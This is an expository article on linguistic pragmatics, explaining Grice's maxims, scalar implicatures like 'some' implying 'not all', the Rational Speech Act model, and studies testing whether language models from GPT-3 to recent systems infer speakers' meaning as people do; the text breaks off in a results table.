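# Whether language models infer what speakers imply as human listeners do

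## What listeners infer beyond the words, and how models are tested as listeners

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words mean. Suppose a traveller asks a colleague how long the train to the airport takes, and the colleague answers, "Around fifty minutes." Literally, this means only that the journey takes close to fifty minutes. Most listeners will also infer a rough range, perhaps forty-five to fifty-five minutes, and rule out thirty. They may conclude that the colleague does not know the exact figure, which linguists call an ignorance inference, and judge the colleague slightly less knowledgeable than if the answer had been "fifty-two". They may also infer that the colleague is being polite, either by leaving out needless precision or by softening the news that the traveller will miss their flight.

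Some of these conclusions conflict. A colleague who knows the timetable might still say "around fifty" because few people plan a trip to the minute, so a listener who infers that the colleague doesn't know the exact time would be wrong. The listener has to guess why the speaker chose these words over others. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now routinely process answers like this one, and researchers have begun to test whether they interpret them as people do.

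### Grice's account of conversation

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice proposed the account that most later work either builds on or disputes. He described conversation as a joint effort towards a shared purpose, however loose, in which each party expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims. Under quantity, speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, just as somebody mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Under quality, they say only what they believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. Under relation, they stay relevant. Under manner, they speak clearly, briefly and in order.

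Some maxims matter more than others. People judge a speaker less harshly for rambling than for saying what the speaker believes to be false. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that speakers normally follow and that can produce its own inferences. Later theories of politeness developed this idea in much more depth.

When a speaker appears to break a maxim, a listener can infer something the speaker did not say. For example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them, hoping to visit a friend, asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer gives less information than the questioner needs, so it appears to break the maxim of quantity. But a speaker who did not know the town could be more specific only by breaking the maxim of quality. A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating therefore concludes that the speaker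 does not know the town.

Another of Grice's examples is a reference letter. A teacher recommending a pupil for a philosophy job writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and attendance regular. Again, this is less information than the reader needs. Ignorance cannot explain the omission this time, because the teacher taught the pupil, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not say so in writing.

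The holiday and letter examples differ in what the listener thinks the speaker could have said. With "around fifty minutes", the listener often doesn't know what else the speaker could have said, so the reason for the vagueness may be ignorance, convenience or tact. Grice accepted that when several explanations would each make the words consistent with the speaker being cooperative, what the speaker conveys is indeterminate among them.

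Grice used the term "conversational implicature" (here "implicature") for something a speaker conveys without stating it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. A listener may grasp an implicature intuitively, but Grice required that an argument could replace the intuition.

### From "some" to "not all"

The best-studied case is the scalar implicature, in which a listener hears a weaker word and infers that a stronger one does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* uses the sentence "Some athletes smoke". Spelled out in full, the listener's reasoning goes like this:

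1. The speaker said that some athletes smoke. Literally, that is true if a few do, and still true if all of them do.
2. The speaker could have said "All athletes smoke". That sentence is no longer and no harder to say, and it is more informative: if it is true, the "some" sentence must be true as well, but not the other way round.
3. Under the maxim of quantity, a cooperative speaker who believed the stronger sentence would have used it.
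4. So the speaker does not believe that all athletes smoke.
5. The speaker presumably knows whether they all do.
6. So the speaker believes that not all athletes smoke and, having done nothing to block that conclusion, conveys it.

Step 5 assumes that the speaker is informed. Without this assumption, the listener stops at step 4, where the speaker may not know whether the stronger claim is true. If somebody asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and hears "Some athletes smoke", the natural conclusion is that the speaker may not know whether all of them do. Later theorists have modeled this kind of reasoning quantitatively, most influentially in the Rational Speech Act model.

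The six-step derivation also predicts inferences that listeners don't make. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are both stronger than "Some athletes smoke", so the steps work equally well with either of them in place of the "all" sentence. Yet nobody who hears the "some" sentence takes the speaker to be denying that several athletes smoke. The Stanford entry concludes that the reasoning looks plausible only because we knew the answer beforehand. A milder response is that listeners need to know which alternatives count, and that this is part of knowing English, since speakers pair "some" with "all" in a way they do not pair it with "several". Either way, a listener or a language model could skip the reasoning and just learn that "some" usually goes with "not all".

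An implicature is weaker than an entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true. The usual test is whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Conversational implicatures* uses the sentence "This is a book about the history of China." It entails that this is a book, so a speaker who adds "but it is not the case that this is a book" contradicts themselves. A listener might also infer from the subject that the book is long, but the speaker can add that it is actually quite short. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke" implies that not all do, but a speaker can take that back by saying "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." "Some athletes smoke, but no athletes do" is a contradiction because the first clause entails that at least some do.

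Linguists call this withdrawal of an implicature "cancellation." Grice explained that an implicature rests on the assumption that the speaker is being cooperative in the usual way, and a speaker can always say otherwise, or the situation can make it plain. The colleague with the train can cancel the implicature by saying, "Around fifty minutes. Fifty-two, to be exact." This removes the impression that the colleague doesn't know the exact time, without contradicting "around fifty minutes."

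### What a language model is

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a token) that could come next in a text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) treats these probabilities as the fundamental unit of what a model computes. The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers make a base model by training the program to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. To make it follow instructions, developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many recent models also write out a passage of reasoning before they answer.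 Whatever a base model has learned about "some" and "around" comes from how people write. The later training teaches it what a good answer to a user looks like, which can change how it interprets those words.

### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question that experimenters ask people. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked six small models a yes-or-no question: whether one can conclude from "The movie is good" that "The movie is not excellent". Other researchers ask for a rating on a scale. Answers from people and models can be compared because both get the same sentence, question and options. The method also works on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect.

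Whether models appear to infer what speakers imply depends on how they are tested. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, cites earlier findings that models' survey answers vary with the wording of the prompt and the order and labels of the options. In Cho's results, for example, nearly all the models scored higher when they had to choose between "not excellent" and "excellent" than when they judged one sentence at a time. But under most phrasings of that choice, the models from the Qwen2 family picked the "not" sentence more or less uniformly across sixty pairs of words, whereas people readily infer "not all" from "some" but much less readily infer "not hot" from "warm". In all of Cho's sample prompts, the "not" sentence is also option 1, so a model that simply preferred the first option would get the same near-perfect score.

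The same model can also give different answers depending on whether it reasons first. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Turning on reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's share of "not all" answers by 51 percentage points. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, and four became less literal. It is not obvious which setting should count as the model's own reading, so a study that reports only one gives an incomplete result.

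### Comparing probabilities

Researchers can also test a model without asking it a question, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two possible continuations. For example, Hu and Levy describe checking whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model does not have to understand a question about the sentence or report on its own knowledge. In their tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar, comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. They concluded that a model that fails when asked may still have the knowledge. The models they tested are now old, but this point does not depend on which models were used.

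Comparing sentence probabilities has a weakness as a test of implicature. Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent", each following "The movie is good". Asking the model directly usually scored higher than this comparison, the reverse of Hu and Levy's pattern. The correlation between the two methods was typically between 0.10 and 0.25 and sometimes negative. One likely reason is that people rarely write down what they imply. A reviewer who has called a film good has no need to add that it is not excellent, so a low probability for that sentence may reflect what writers leave out more than what readers would infer.

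A compromise is to ask the question and measure the probability the model gives each answer option. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether models recognise when a speaker cancels an implicature. It follows each of 271 implicatures, many of them from real conversations or news articles, with a remark that undercuts it. After "Some places nail them for tax", for instance, the speaker adds, "I think they all do that now." A model recognises the cancellation if its probability for "Not all places nail them for tax" drops. This method detects small changes that a yes-or-no answer would hide. For implicatures from real telephone conversations, the best model's probability dropped in 84% of cases, while people's ratings dropped in 92%.

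They also ran a control that every such test should include: they removed the context and the utterance and asked the models only about the implied belief. Two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, still favoured "not all" on every item. That answer is reasonable, since "Not all places nail them for tax" is probably true whatever anyone has said. But a perfect score on these items is therefore no evidence that a model inferred anything from the speaker's words.

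The other limit is that companies often do not expose their models' probabilities. For the closed models, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had to sample ten answers per question and count how often each one came up.

### Sampling many answers

Listeners can differ in whether they take "some" to imply "not all", and experimenters study how many make the inference. To look for similar variation in a model, they ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in each answer. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, did this with 60 sentences about what people can do, half containing "even" and half "only". They had 108 people rate the ability of the person in each sentence from 1 to 5, and had Llama 3.3 70B rate every sentence twenty times under each of four layouts of the scale, giving 4,800 answers in all. People's ratings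 averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. Like people, the model gave higher ratings to the "only" sentences, but its gap between the two words was about 60% larger.

The 5.00 is exact because the model gave every "only" sentence the top rating every time. Raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, barely changed this in a test on a subset of the items. Randomness can only spread answers over options the model already gives some weight.

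Newer models have the same problem. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compared models' estimates of how people answer survey questions with the real answers. Two runs of the same model made nearly the same errors, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 across four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and averaging the runs improved on the better one by only 1% to 3%. Having a model answer as sixteen invented people did not consistently improve the estimates. Repeated sampling shows how consistent a model's answer is, but not how a population would divide, because the runs vary around one judgment while people's judgments differ.

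Some researchers therefore ask the model to estimate what share of people would choose each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested this format alongside the usual request for a single answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues adopted it in *CogGym* (2026) after finding that the model's repeated answers clustered too tightly to compare with people's. These estimates are predictions about people, however, and may differ from how the model itself responds to a sentence. A model could correctly predict that most listeners will hear "not all" in "some" and still read the word literally in its next conversation.

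Models' average answers still match people's much less closely than two groups of people match each other. Wu and colleagues ran 50 models through 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including pragmatic language use, and correlated each model's average answers with people's. On the text experiments, the best models reached a squared correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants.

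## What the speaker knows and what "some" means

If a colleague says that some of the invoices have gone out, most listeners will conclude that some have not, but only because they think the colleague has checked the whole pile. If the colleague has looked at two invoices out of thirty, "some" is the most they can safely say. An experimenter can therefore test how a listener arrives at "not all" by keeping the words the same and changing how much the speaker has seen. A listener who reasons about the speaker should become less sure of "not all" when the speaker has seen less, while one who has merely learned that "some" goes with "not all" should give the same answer every time.

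### Two steps from "some" to "not all"

In the six-step derivation above, the maxim of quantity lets the listener conclude only that the speaker does not believe that all the invoices have gone out, which is also true of a speaker who has no idea. To conclude that the speaker believes that not all have gone out, the listener has to assume that the speaker knows whether they all have.

Linguists usually call this extra premise the competence assumption. "Informed-speaker assumption" is a clearer name, because a competent speaker may not have looked. The online textbook chapter *Modeling pragmatic inference* credits the linguist Bart Geurts with calling the whole line of reasoning the "standard recipe". The recipe's last step is that if the speaker knows that not all the invoices have gone out, then not all of them have.

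Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give an example in which the listener should not take "some" to imply "not all." Somebody sees an empty plate with pizza crumbs on John's desk and says, "John ate some of the pizza." The speaker has not seen the box and so doesn't know whether John ate all of it. A listener who knows this shouldn't conclude that any pizza is left.

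### "Not all" by default, or from grammar

Some linguists think listeners can get from "some" to "not all" without reasoning about the speaker. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, summarise two opposing views. Stephen Levinson holds that listeners have general expectations about how people use words, so they take "some" to mean "not all" by default and withdraw the inference if the context makes it irrelevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson hold that the context determines whether listeners make the inference at all, and that making it takes effort. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector hold a third view, that "not all" comes from the grammar, roughly as if the sentence contained a silent "only".

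The best-known evidence on whether inferring "not all" from "some" takes effort comes from Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck, who asked people whether "Some elephants are mammals" is true. The sentence is true if "some" can include "all" and false if it means "some but not all". Most people called it false. According to Kou and colleagues, people who reject such sentences take longer to respond, and people reject them less often under time pressure or when they have to hold something else in memory. This suggests that the inference takes effort, although other researchers dispute this.

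The preceding question also affects how people process "some". Cho and Kim describe a study in which people read "I folded some sweaters" as an answer to either "Did you fold all the sweaters?" or "Did you fold any sweaters?" After the "all" question, where the reply has to convey "not all", readers found it less natural and measures of their effort were higher.

Neither finding settles the role of the speaker's knowledge, because the speaker is informed in both cases. Everyone knows that all elephants are mammals, and people know which sweaters they have folded. A better test is to vary what the speaker has seen. A default account can handle an uninformed speaker, since the listener can withdraw "not all" on learning that the speaker hasn't checked. But it gives no particular reason for the inference to weaken gradually as the speaker knows less. The grammatical account gives the speaker's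 knowledge no obvious role.

### Laura's letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, ran the experiment that researchers later adapted for language models. Fifty people read short scenarios online. In one, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and three letters have arrived today. Laura phones to say she has looked at one, two or three of them, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." The phrase "almost always" matters because, if checks were rare, people would doubt that all three letters had one whatever Laura said.

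Participants answered by dividing $100 among the options, so someone who was unsure could put $60 on three checks and $40 on two. They bet on the number of checks before Laura's call and again after it, and then on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks. Each person saw three of the six scenarios, one in which the speaker had looked at one object, one with two objects and one with three.

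The last question was necessary because people didn't always accept that Laura was uninformed. On average, they bet $27 that she knew the exact number when she had looked at one letter, $35 when she had looked at two, and $93 when she had looked at all three. Perhaps some participants imagined that she had found out another way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller first analysed only the trials in which the participant bet at least $70 on the expected answer, which left 105 of 150.

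When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet far less on three checks than on two, as expected if "some" implies "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, the bets on two and three checks did not differ significantly. Bets on three were also significantly lower when she had seen every letter than in either of the other cases. With only about thirty trials left in each partial-knowledge condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small "not all" inference there. But people clearly interpreted "some" differently depending on how many letters Laura had seen.

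Another fifty people read the same scenarios with a number in place of "some". In the most interesting case, Laura has looked at two letters and says that one has a check. Three checks are impossible, since she would then have seen two. The unopened letter could still contain one, so there may be one check or two. As this reasoning predicts, people bet significantly more on one check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two.

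The result for numbers is harder for rival accounts to explain. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that a grammatical theory could add a rule that switches the inference off when the speaker is ignorant. But that rule alone would not produce an inference that rules out three and leaves two possible. The theory would also need to explain how exactly what the speaker has seen affects the interpretation.

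### The Rational Speech Act model

Goodman and Stuhlmüller's explanation is a version of the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which treats Grice's reasoning as a calculation. Scontras and colleagues build the model in three layers. In the formulas below, s is a possible state of the world, such as "two letters have checks", and u is something the speaker might say. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values of the right-hand side for all the possibilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

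The literal listener takes the words to be true and makes no further inference:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here P(s) is how likely the state was before anyone spoke, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false.

The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the truth:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for example its length. The rationality parameter α determines how reliably the speaker picks the best option. When α is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and when it is very high, the speaker almost always picks the best option.

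The pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance, asking in which states the speaker would probably have chosen it:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula closely matches Grice's maxims. It rules out false utterances (quality), favours informative ones (quantity) and penalises ones that take more effort to produce (manner).

This version assumes an informed speaker, since S₁ depends on the true state. For a speaker who has made only a partial observation, o, the model averages over the states that the speaker still considers possible:

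S₁(u | o) ∝ exp(α · E[log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The E stands for this average, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each state is. A listener who knows how many letters Laura opened, but not what she found, also averages over what she might have found:

L₁(s | u, a) ∝ P(s) · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · S₁(u | o)

The variable a is the speaker's access, the number of letters she opened. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an utterance with any chance of being false has an average of minus infinity. The speaker therefore says only what she is certain is true.

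Suppose each of the three letters has an even chance of containing a check, independently of the others. Laura can say that none, some or all of the letters have checks, all three utterances have the same cost, and α is 1. Before she speaks, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three checks are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. On hearing "some", the literal listener rules out zero and rescales the rest to 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

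Now suppose Laura has looked at all three letters. If they all have checks, the literal listener would guess this with probability 1 after hearing "all" and 1/7 after hearing "some", so she says "some" one time in eight. If one or two letters have checks, "some" is the only true thing she can say. The pragmatic listener multiplies each state's starting probability by the chance that she would say "some" in that state, which gives 3/8 for one check, 3/8 for two and 1/64 for three. After rescaling, the probability of three checks is 1/49, or about 0.02.

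If Laura has opened only one letter and found a check, "none" is false and "all" might be false, so she will say "some" whatever the other two letters contain. The listener learns only that the letter she opened has a check. Each of the others still has an even chance of containing one, so the probability of three checks is ½ × ½, or 0.25.

| | 0 checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
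| Before Laura speaks | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| "Some", taken literally | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| "Some", Laura saw three letters | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| "Some", Laura saw two letters | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| "Some", Laura saw one letter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring what a speaker implies by comparing the pragmatic listener's beliefs with those of a listener who only takes the words to be true. By that measure, Laura implies "not all" when she has seen all three letters, because the probability of three checks is 0.02 for the pragmatic listener and 0.14 for the other. When she has seen only one or two letters, the pragmatic listener's probability is above 0.14, so she does not imply it.

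In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's own version, the literal listener ignores how likely each state was beforehand, so the probability of three checks when Laura has seen all three letters is 0.04 instead of 0.02. Their speaker, according to Scontras and colleagues, deals with uncertainty by imagining one state that fits the evidence and describing that state. Such a speaker can say "some" after opening one letter and finding no check in it. On the same assumptions as in the table, a listener who knows only that Laura opened one letter would then put 0.13 on three checks and 0.12 on no checks at all. The speaker's behavior is odd because Grice's maxim of quality forbids saying things without adequate evidence, and *Modeling pragmatic inference* sets the problem as an exercise for readers.

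### Working out whether the speaker is informed

Listeners often don't know how much the speaker has seen, and in the RSA model they can infer this as well. *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) describes a simple case in which either all the students in a class passed a test or only some did, with equal probability. There is an even chance that the speaker has seen the results, and the speaker can say that "some" or "all" passed.

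With α at 1 and equal costs, a speaker who has seen that everyone passed says "some" a third of the time. A speaker who has seen that only some passed always says "some". A speaker who hasn't seen the results also always says "some", because "all" might be false. A listener who hears "some" therefore lowers the probability that everyone passed from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the probability that the speaker hasn't seen the results from 0.5 to 0.6. If the listener knew that the speaker had seen the results, the probability that everyone passed would fall to 0.25. A listener who hears "all" can be certain that the speaker has seen the results.

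So listeners can assume to varying degrees that a speaker is informed. The more confident they are that the speaker has looked, the more strongly they infer "not all" from "some", and the speaker's choice of word itself affects that confidence. The inference that a speaker does not know matters even more for words such as "at least" and "around".

### How well the model describes people

Goodman and Stuhlmüller set α to 3.4 and the chance that each object has the property to 62%, choosing both values to fit the results of both experiments. With these values, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's average bets. The 62% is surprisingly low for scenarios in which the property "almost always" holds. In a second analysis, they kept every trial and used each participant's own bets about the objects and the speaker's knowledge. The correlation was 0.95 for the average bets, and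 the median correlation for individual participants was 0.75. The fit is good for a model with so few adjustable parameters, though other models might have fitted these bets as well.

The basic model does less well when people have strong expectations about the world. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment by Judith Degen and others in which John throws fifteen marbles into a pool and Kevin, who saw what happened to all of them, says that some sank. Because marbles nearly always sink, the model should still give a high probability to all of them having sunk, but people conclude that some did not. Degen and her colleagues account for this by letting the listener in the model infer that the situation is unusual, for example that these marbles sometimes float.

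### How GPT-3 interpreted Laura

In *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott tried the letters scenario on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Trott varied whether Laura had looked at one, two or three letters and whether she said that "none", "some" or "all" had checks, which made nine conditions, all based on one scenario. GPT-3 took "some" to mean two of the three letters regardless of how many Laura had looked at.

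Trott also asked GPT-3 whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks. It answered "yes" only twice, both times when she had said "all", and in one of those cases she had opened only two letters. When Trott removed Laura's statement about the checks and left only the number of letters she had opened, GPT-3 answered correctly all three times. GPT-3 could apparently work out what Laura knew, but did not use this to interpret "some".

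If Laura says "all", it is reasonable to infer that she knows, and the RSA listener infers this too. But she must also know if she says "none", and in that case GPT-3 answered that she did not. Trott concluded that GPT-3 behaved more as if "not all" were part of the meaning of "some", but warned that one scenario is very little evidence.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) ran a much larger follow-up test in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Their inventory, EPITOME, contains six tasks that psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and think. For the "some" task, they wrote forty new passages modelled on Goodman and Stuhlmüller's scenarios. In one, David orders three pizzas that almost always have cheese in the crust. The main model was text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had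 trained to follow instructions. They measured the probability the model gave each answer from 0 to 3 and treated these probabilities as bets.

A response counted as correct if the bet on three fell after an informed speaker said "some", and if it did not fall after a partly informed speaker said it. GPT-3, trained to follow instructions, scored 25%, against an average of 56% for 126 students. Among older GPT-3 models without that training, accuracy rose with size from 17% to 50%, so the largest did better than the instruction-trained model. The instruction-trained model gave three a higher probability than two when the speaker was informed and a lower probability than two when the speaker was not, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

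These scores are hard to interpret. Each passage comes in three versions, and the speaker is only partly informed in two of them. Someone who ignored the word "some" and never lowered their bet on three would be right in those two versions and score 67%. This is higher than the students' average, although the comparison is inexact because Jones and colleagues excluded many of the students' responses.

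The students also did not behave like Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants. They bet more on two than on three when the speaker was informed, as expected, but also when the speaker was only partly informed. One possible reason is that "some of the pizzas" is ambiguous. If David has looked at two pizzas, "the pizzas" might mean just those two, and he is fully informed about them. He then implies that one of the two has no cheese in its crust, so a low bet on three makes sense.

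GPT-3's apparent failure in Trott's experiment was to read "some" as "not all" regardless of what Laura had seen, but the students did much the same on average. So whether such a model differs from people depends on which group of people it is compared with, and on a detail of wording that neither experiment was designed to test.

The results for numbers are clearer. When 116 other students read passages with "one", "two" or "three" in place of "some", they reproduced all the main effects that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had found. The students scored 72% on average and GPT-3 scored 45%, and larger models did not do significantly better. When an informed speaker said "one", GPT-3 gave two a higher probability than one. How much the speaker had seen still helped to predict the students' bets after Jones and colleagues controlled for GPT-3's predictions. They concluded that learning patterns in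 text, at least to the extent that GPT-3 had, did not fully explain how people did this task. These models are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

Cho and Kim tested even older models, BERT and GPT-2, and varied the question instead of the speaker. Without context, BERT represented 170 of 198 sentences such as "Some information should be secret" as closer to the "not all" version than to the "possibly all" version, and GPT-2 did so for 145. BERT's results did not depend on whether the sentence answered an "all" question or an "any" question. The sentence was slightly less predictable for GPT-2 after an "all" question, which Cho and Kim took as a sign that the inference required extra effort. The difference may only show that writers are a little less likely to use "some" in an answer when they have just used "all" in the question.

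### Tests on newer models

The two 2026 studies discussed earlier, by Cho and by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, both test scalar implicature without systematically varying what the speaker knows. Cho frames the comparison between probabilities and prompted answers using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone knows about a language, and performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. If a model had a stable understanding of scalar implicature, the two methods should broadly agree, so the weak correlations between them are evidence against such an understanding.

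The results also varied between models. Contrary to the general pattern, Flan-T5, the older of the two model families, sometimes did better when Cho compared probabilities. Larger Flan-T5 models generally gave better answers to prompts, but larger Qwen2 models did not. Only certain combinations of model and question reproduced the gradual variation in people's inferences across word pairs. Cho concluded that the results reflect an interaction between what the models have learned and how they are tested, not a stable ability.

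That is a sensible reading of the results, but the test leaves out the part of the theory that concerns the speaker. For example, it gives no information about who said "The movie is good" or whether they saw the whole film. A model could do well by learning which words people contrast, so the test can't show whether it considers the speaker. The models were also small, and the largest had seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

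The strongest models that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, were as good as people at recognising the scalar implicature "not all" in sentences with "some" from real telephone calls. But the informed-speaker assumption is doubtful for some of these sentences. Somebody who says that "some places nail them for tax" has probably not checked every place. A listener who reasoned carefully about the speaker might therefore hesitate to infer "not all", unlike one who always took "some" that way.

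I have found only one recent study that varies the speaker's knowledge directly.

Kou and colleagues wrote fifty scenarios, modelled on Goodman and Stuhlmüller's, in which the speaker has either full or partial knowledge. In a blind check of 24 of them, human annotators chose the intended interpretation every time. But the study's main findings come from isolated sentences such as "Some boys play", with no information about the speaker.

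Those findings still bear on whether "not all" is a default. Kou and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off at various points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens and 1% at the end. In about two-thirds of its reasoning passages, it would have answered "not all" at some early point but ended up with the literal reading. Kou and colleagues think this fits Levinson's account, in which the inference arises automatically and the listener then withdraws it. The evidence is indirect, because forcing an early answer does not show what the model would otherwise have been "thinking" at that point. The larger Qwen3-32B also showed no early rise, only the later fall.

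The pattern is roughly the reverse of the one that Bott and Noveck's line of work found in people. People under time pressure tend to read "Some elephants are mammals" literally and accept it, while those with more time more often reject it. GPT-5 also showed the shift towards literal readings that Kou and colleagues found in most open models. Its share of "not all" answers fell by 21 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. But reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some". Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less literal when it had to answer yes or no, though slightly more literal when it had three options.

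Training seems to matter as much as reasoning. The base version of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, chose "not all" for 76% of the "some" sentences. After training on examples of written reasoning, it did so for 40%, even when it answered without reasoning first. A Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning moved in the opposite direction, from 41% to 86%. A model's default reading of "some" therefore depends on how its developers trained it as well as on how people use the word.

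A literal answer does not always show a failure to understand the speaker. Kou and colleagues asked whether one would conclude that the speaker believes that not all boys play. This is the stronger of the two conclusions in the standard recipe, and it is justified only if the speaker is informed. Nothing in "Some boys play" shows whether the speaker has seen all the boys, so a careful listener could reasonably answer "no". Kou and colleagues instead explain the models' literal answers by saying that the models use their reasoning to check what the sentence strictly entails. Both explanations predict a "no" for the bare sentence. If the speaker has plainly seen every boy, a listener who was only being cautious should switch to "yes", while one who was checking the logic should still answer "no".

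## What "or", "at least", "around" and round numbers convey

A listener infers "not all" from "some" by assuming that the speaker knows the full facts. Other expressions suggest that the speaker doesn't. If a colleague says that a missing invoice is "in the drawer or on the desk", most people will conclude that the colleague doesn't know which. This is an ignorance inference, and "at least four invoices" or "around twenty" can prompt one too. Listeners can easily get it wrong, because people who know the exact figure also say "around twenty", or "twenty" when the number is nineteen.

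### Why "or" suggests that the speaker doesn't know

Listeners who hear "This box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" usually infer that the speaker isn't certain of either color, which linguists call the uncertainty inference. They also infer that the speaker thinks each color is possible, called the possibility inference.

The traditional explanation works much like the derivation of "not all". The speaker could have said "This box contains a blue ball", which is shorter and more informative. A cooperative speaker who believed that would have said it, so the listener infers that the speaker isn't certain there is a blue ball. The same goes for yellow. The listener can then infer that the speaker considers both colors possible. If the speaker were sure that the box contained a blue or yellow ball, and sure that it contained no yellow one, they would have to be sure that it contained a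 blue one, which the listener has already ruled out.

With "some", the listener would now add the informed-speaker assumption, but with "or" that assumption leads to a contradiction. A speaker who knows whether there is a blue ball, and doesn't believe there is one, must believe there isn't. If the same holds for yellow, the speaker believes the box contains neither and has said something false. The listener therefore has to drop the assumption and conclude that the speaker doesn't know.

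Another explanation needs little of this reasoning. *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothesis from the linguist Maria Aloni that people overlook cases in which a sentence is true only because something is absent. "Fewer than three circles are red" is true if no circles are red, but people tend to ignore that case and conclude that some are. Aloni suggests that they do so because concrete cases take less mental effort. A listener who hears "blue or yellow" would similarly picture a case with a blue ball and a case with a yellow one, and ignore the chance that one color was impossible. On this account, listeners can infer possibility without first inferring uncertainty.

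### The mystery box

Linguists have used a game to compare these explanations. Participants see three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", which always has the same contents as one of the open ones. A child called Sam or Mia, who knows this rule, says something about the mystery box, and participants judge the sentence "good" or "bad". Because of the rule, participants know exactly what the child can know.

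Suppose each open box holds one yellow ball. The child must know that the mystery box contains a yellow ball too. "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" is literally true, but participants who infer ignorance should call it bad. The same boxes can test a scalar implicature. "It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball" is also literally true, but it falsely implies that this isn't certain. People draw the ignorance inference more readily than the scalar implicature, which is hard to explain for theories that derive both in the same way.

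Adding a blue ball to one of the open boxes makes blue possible, but the child is still certain of yellow, so the uncertainty inference is false. People accept the "or" sentence more often in this case than when there is no blue ball. If they inferred possibility only from uncertainty, they should reject the sentence in both cases.

Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, gave this task to sixteen language models. They described the boxes in words and included the practice trials that human participants had seen, with the correct answers. They took a model's judgment to be whichever word, "good" or "bad", it gave the higher probability. They then analysed the five models that did best on control sentences, which are plainly right or wrong whatever the listener infers. These models are now old. OpenAI had already withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5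 they tested before they submitted the paper, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control accuracy: "or" compared with "possible" | 89% | 94% | 69% |
| Control accuracy: uncertainty compared with possibility | 95% | 72% | 90% |
| Control accuracy: "or" combined with "every" or "must" | 94% | 76% | 86% |
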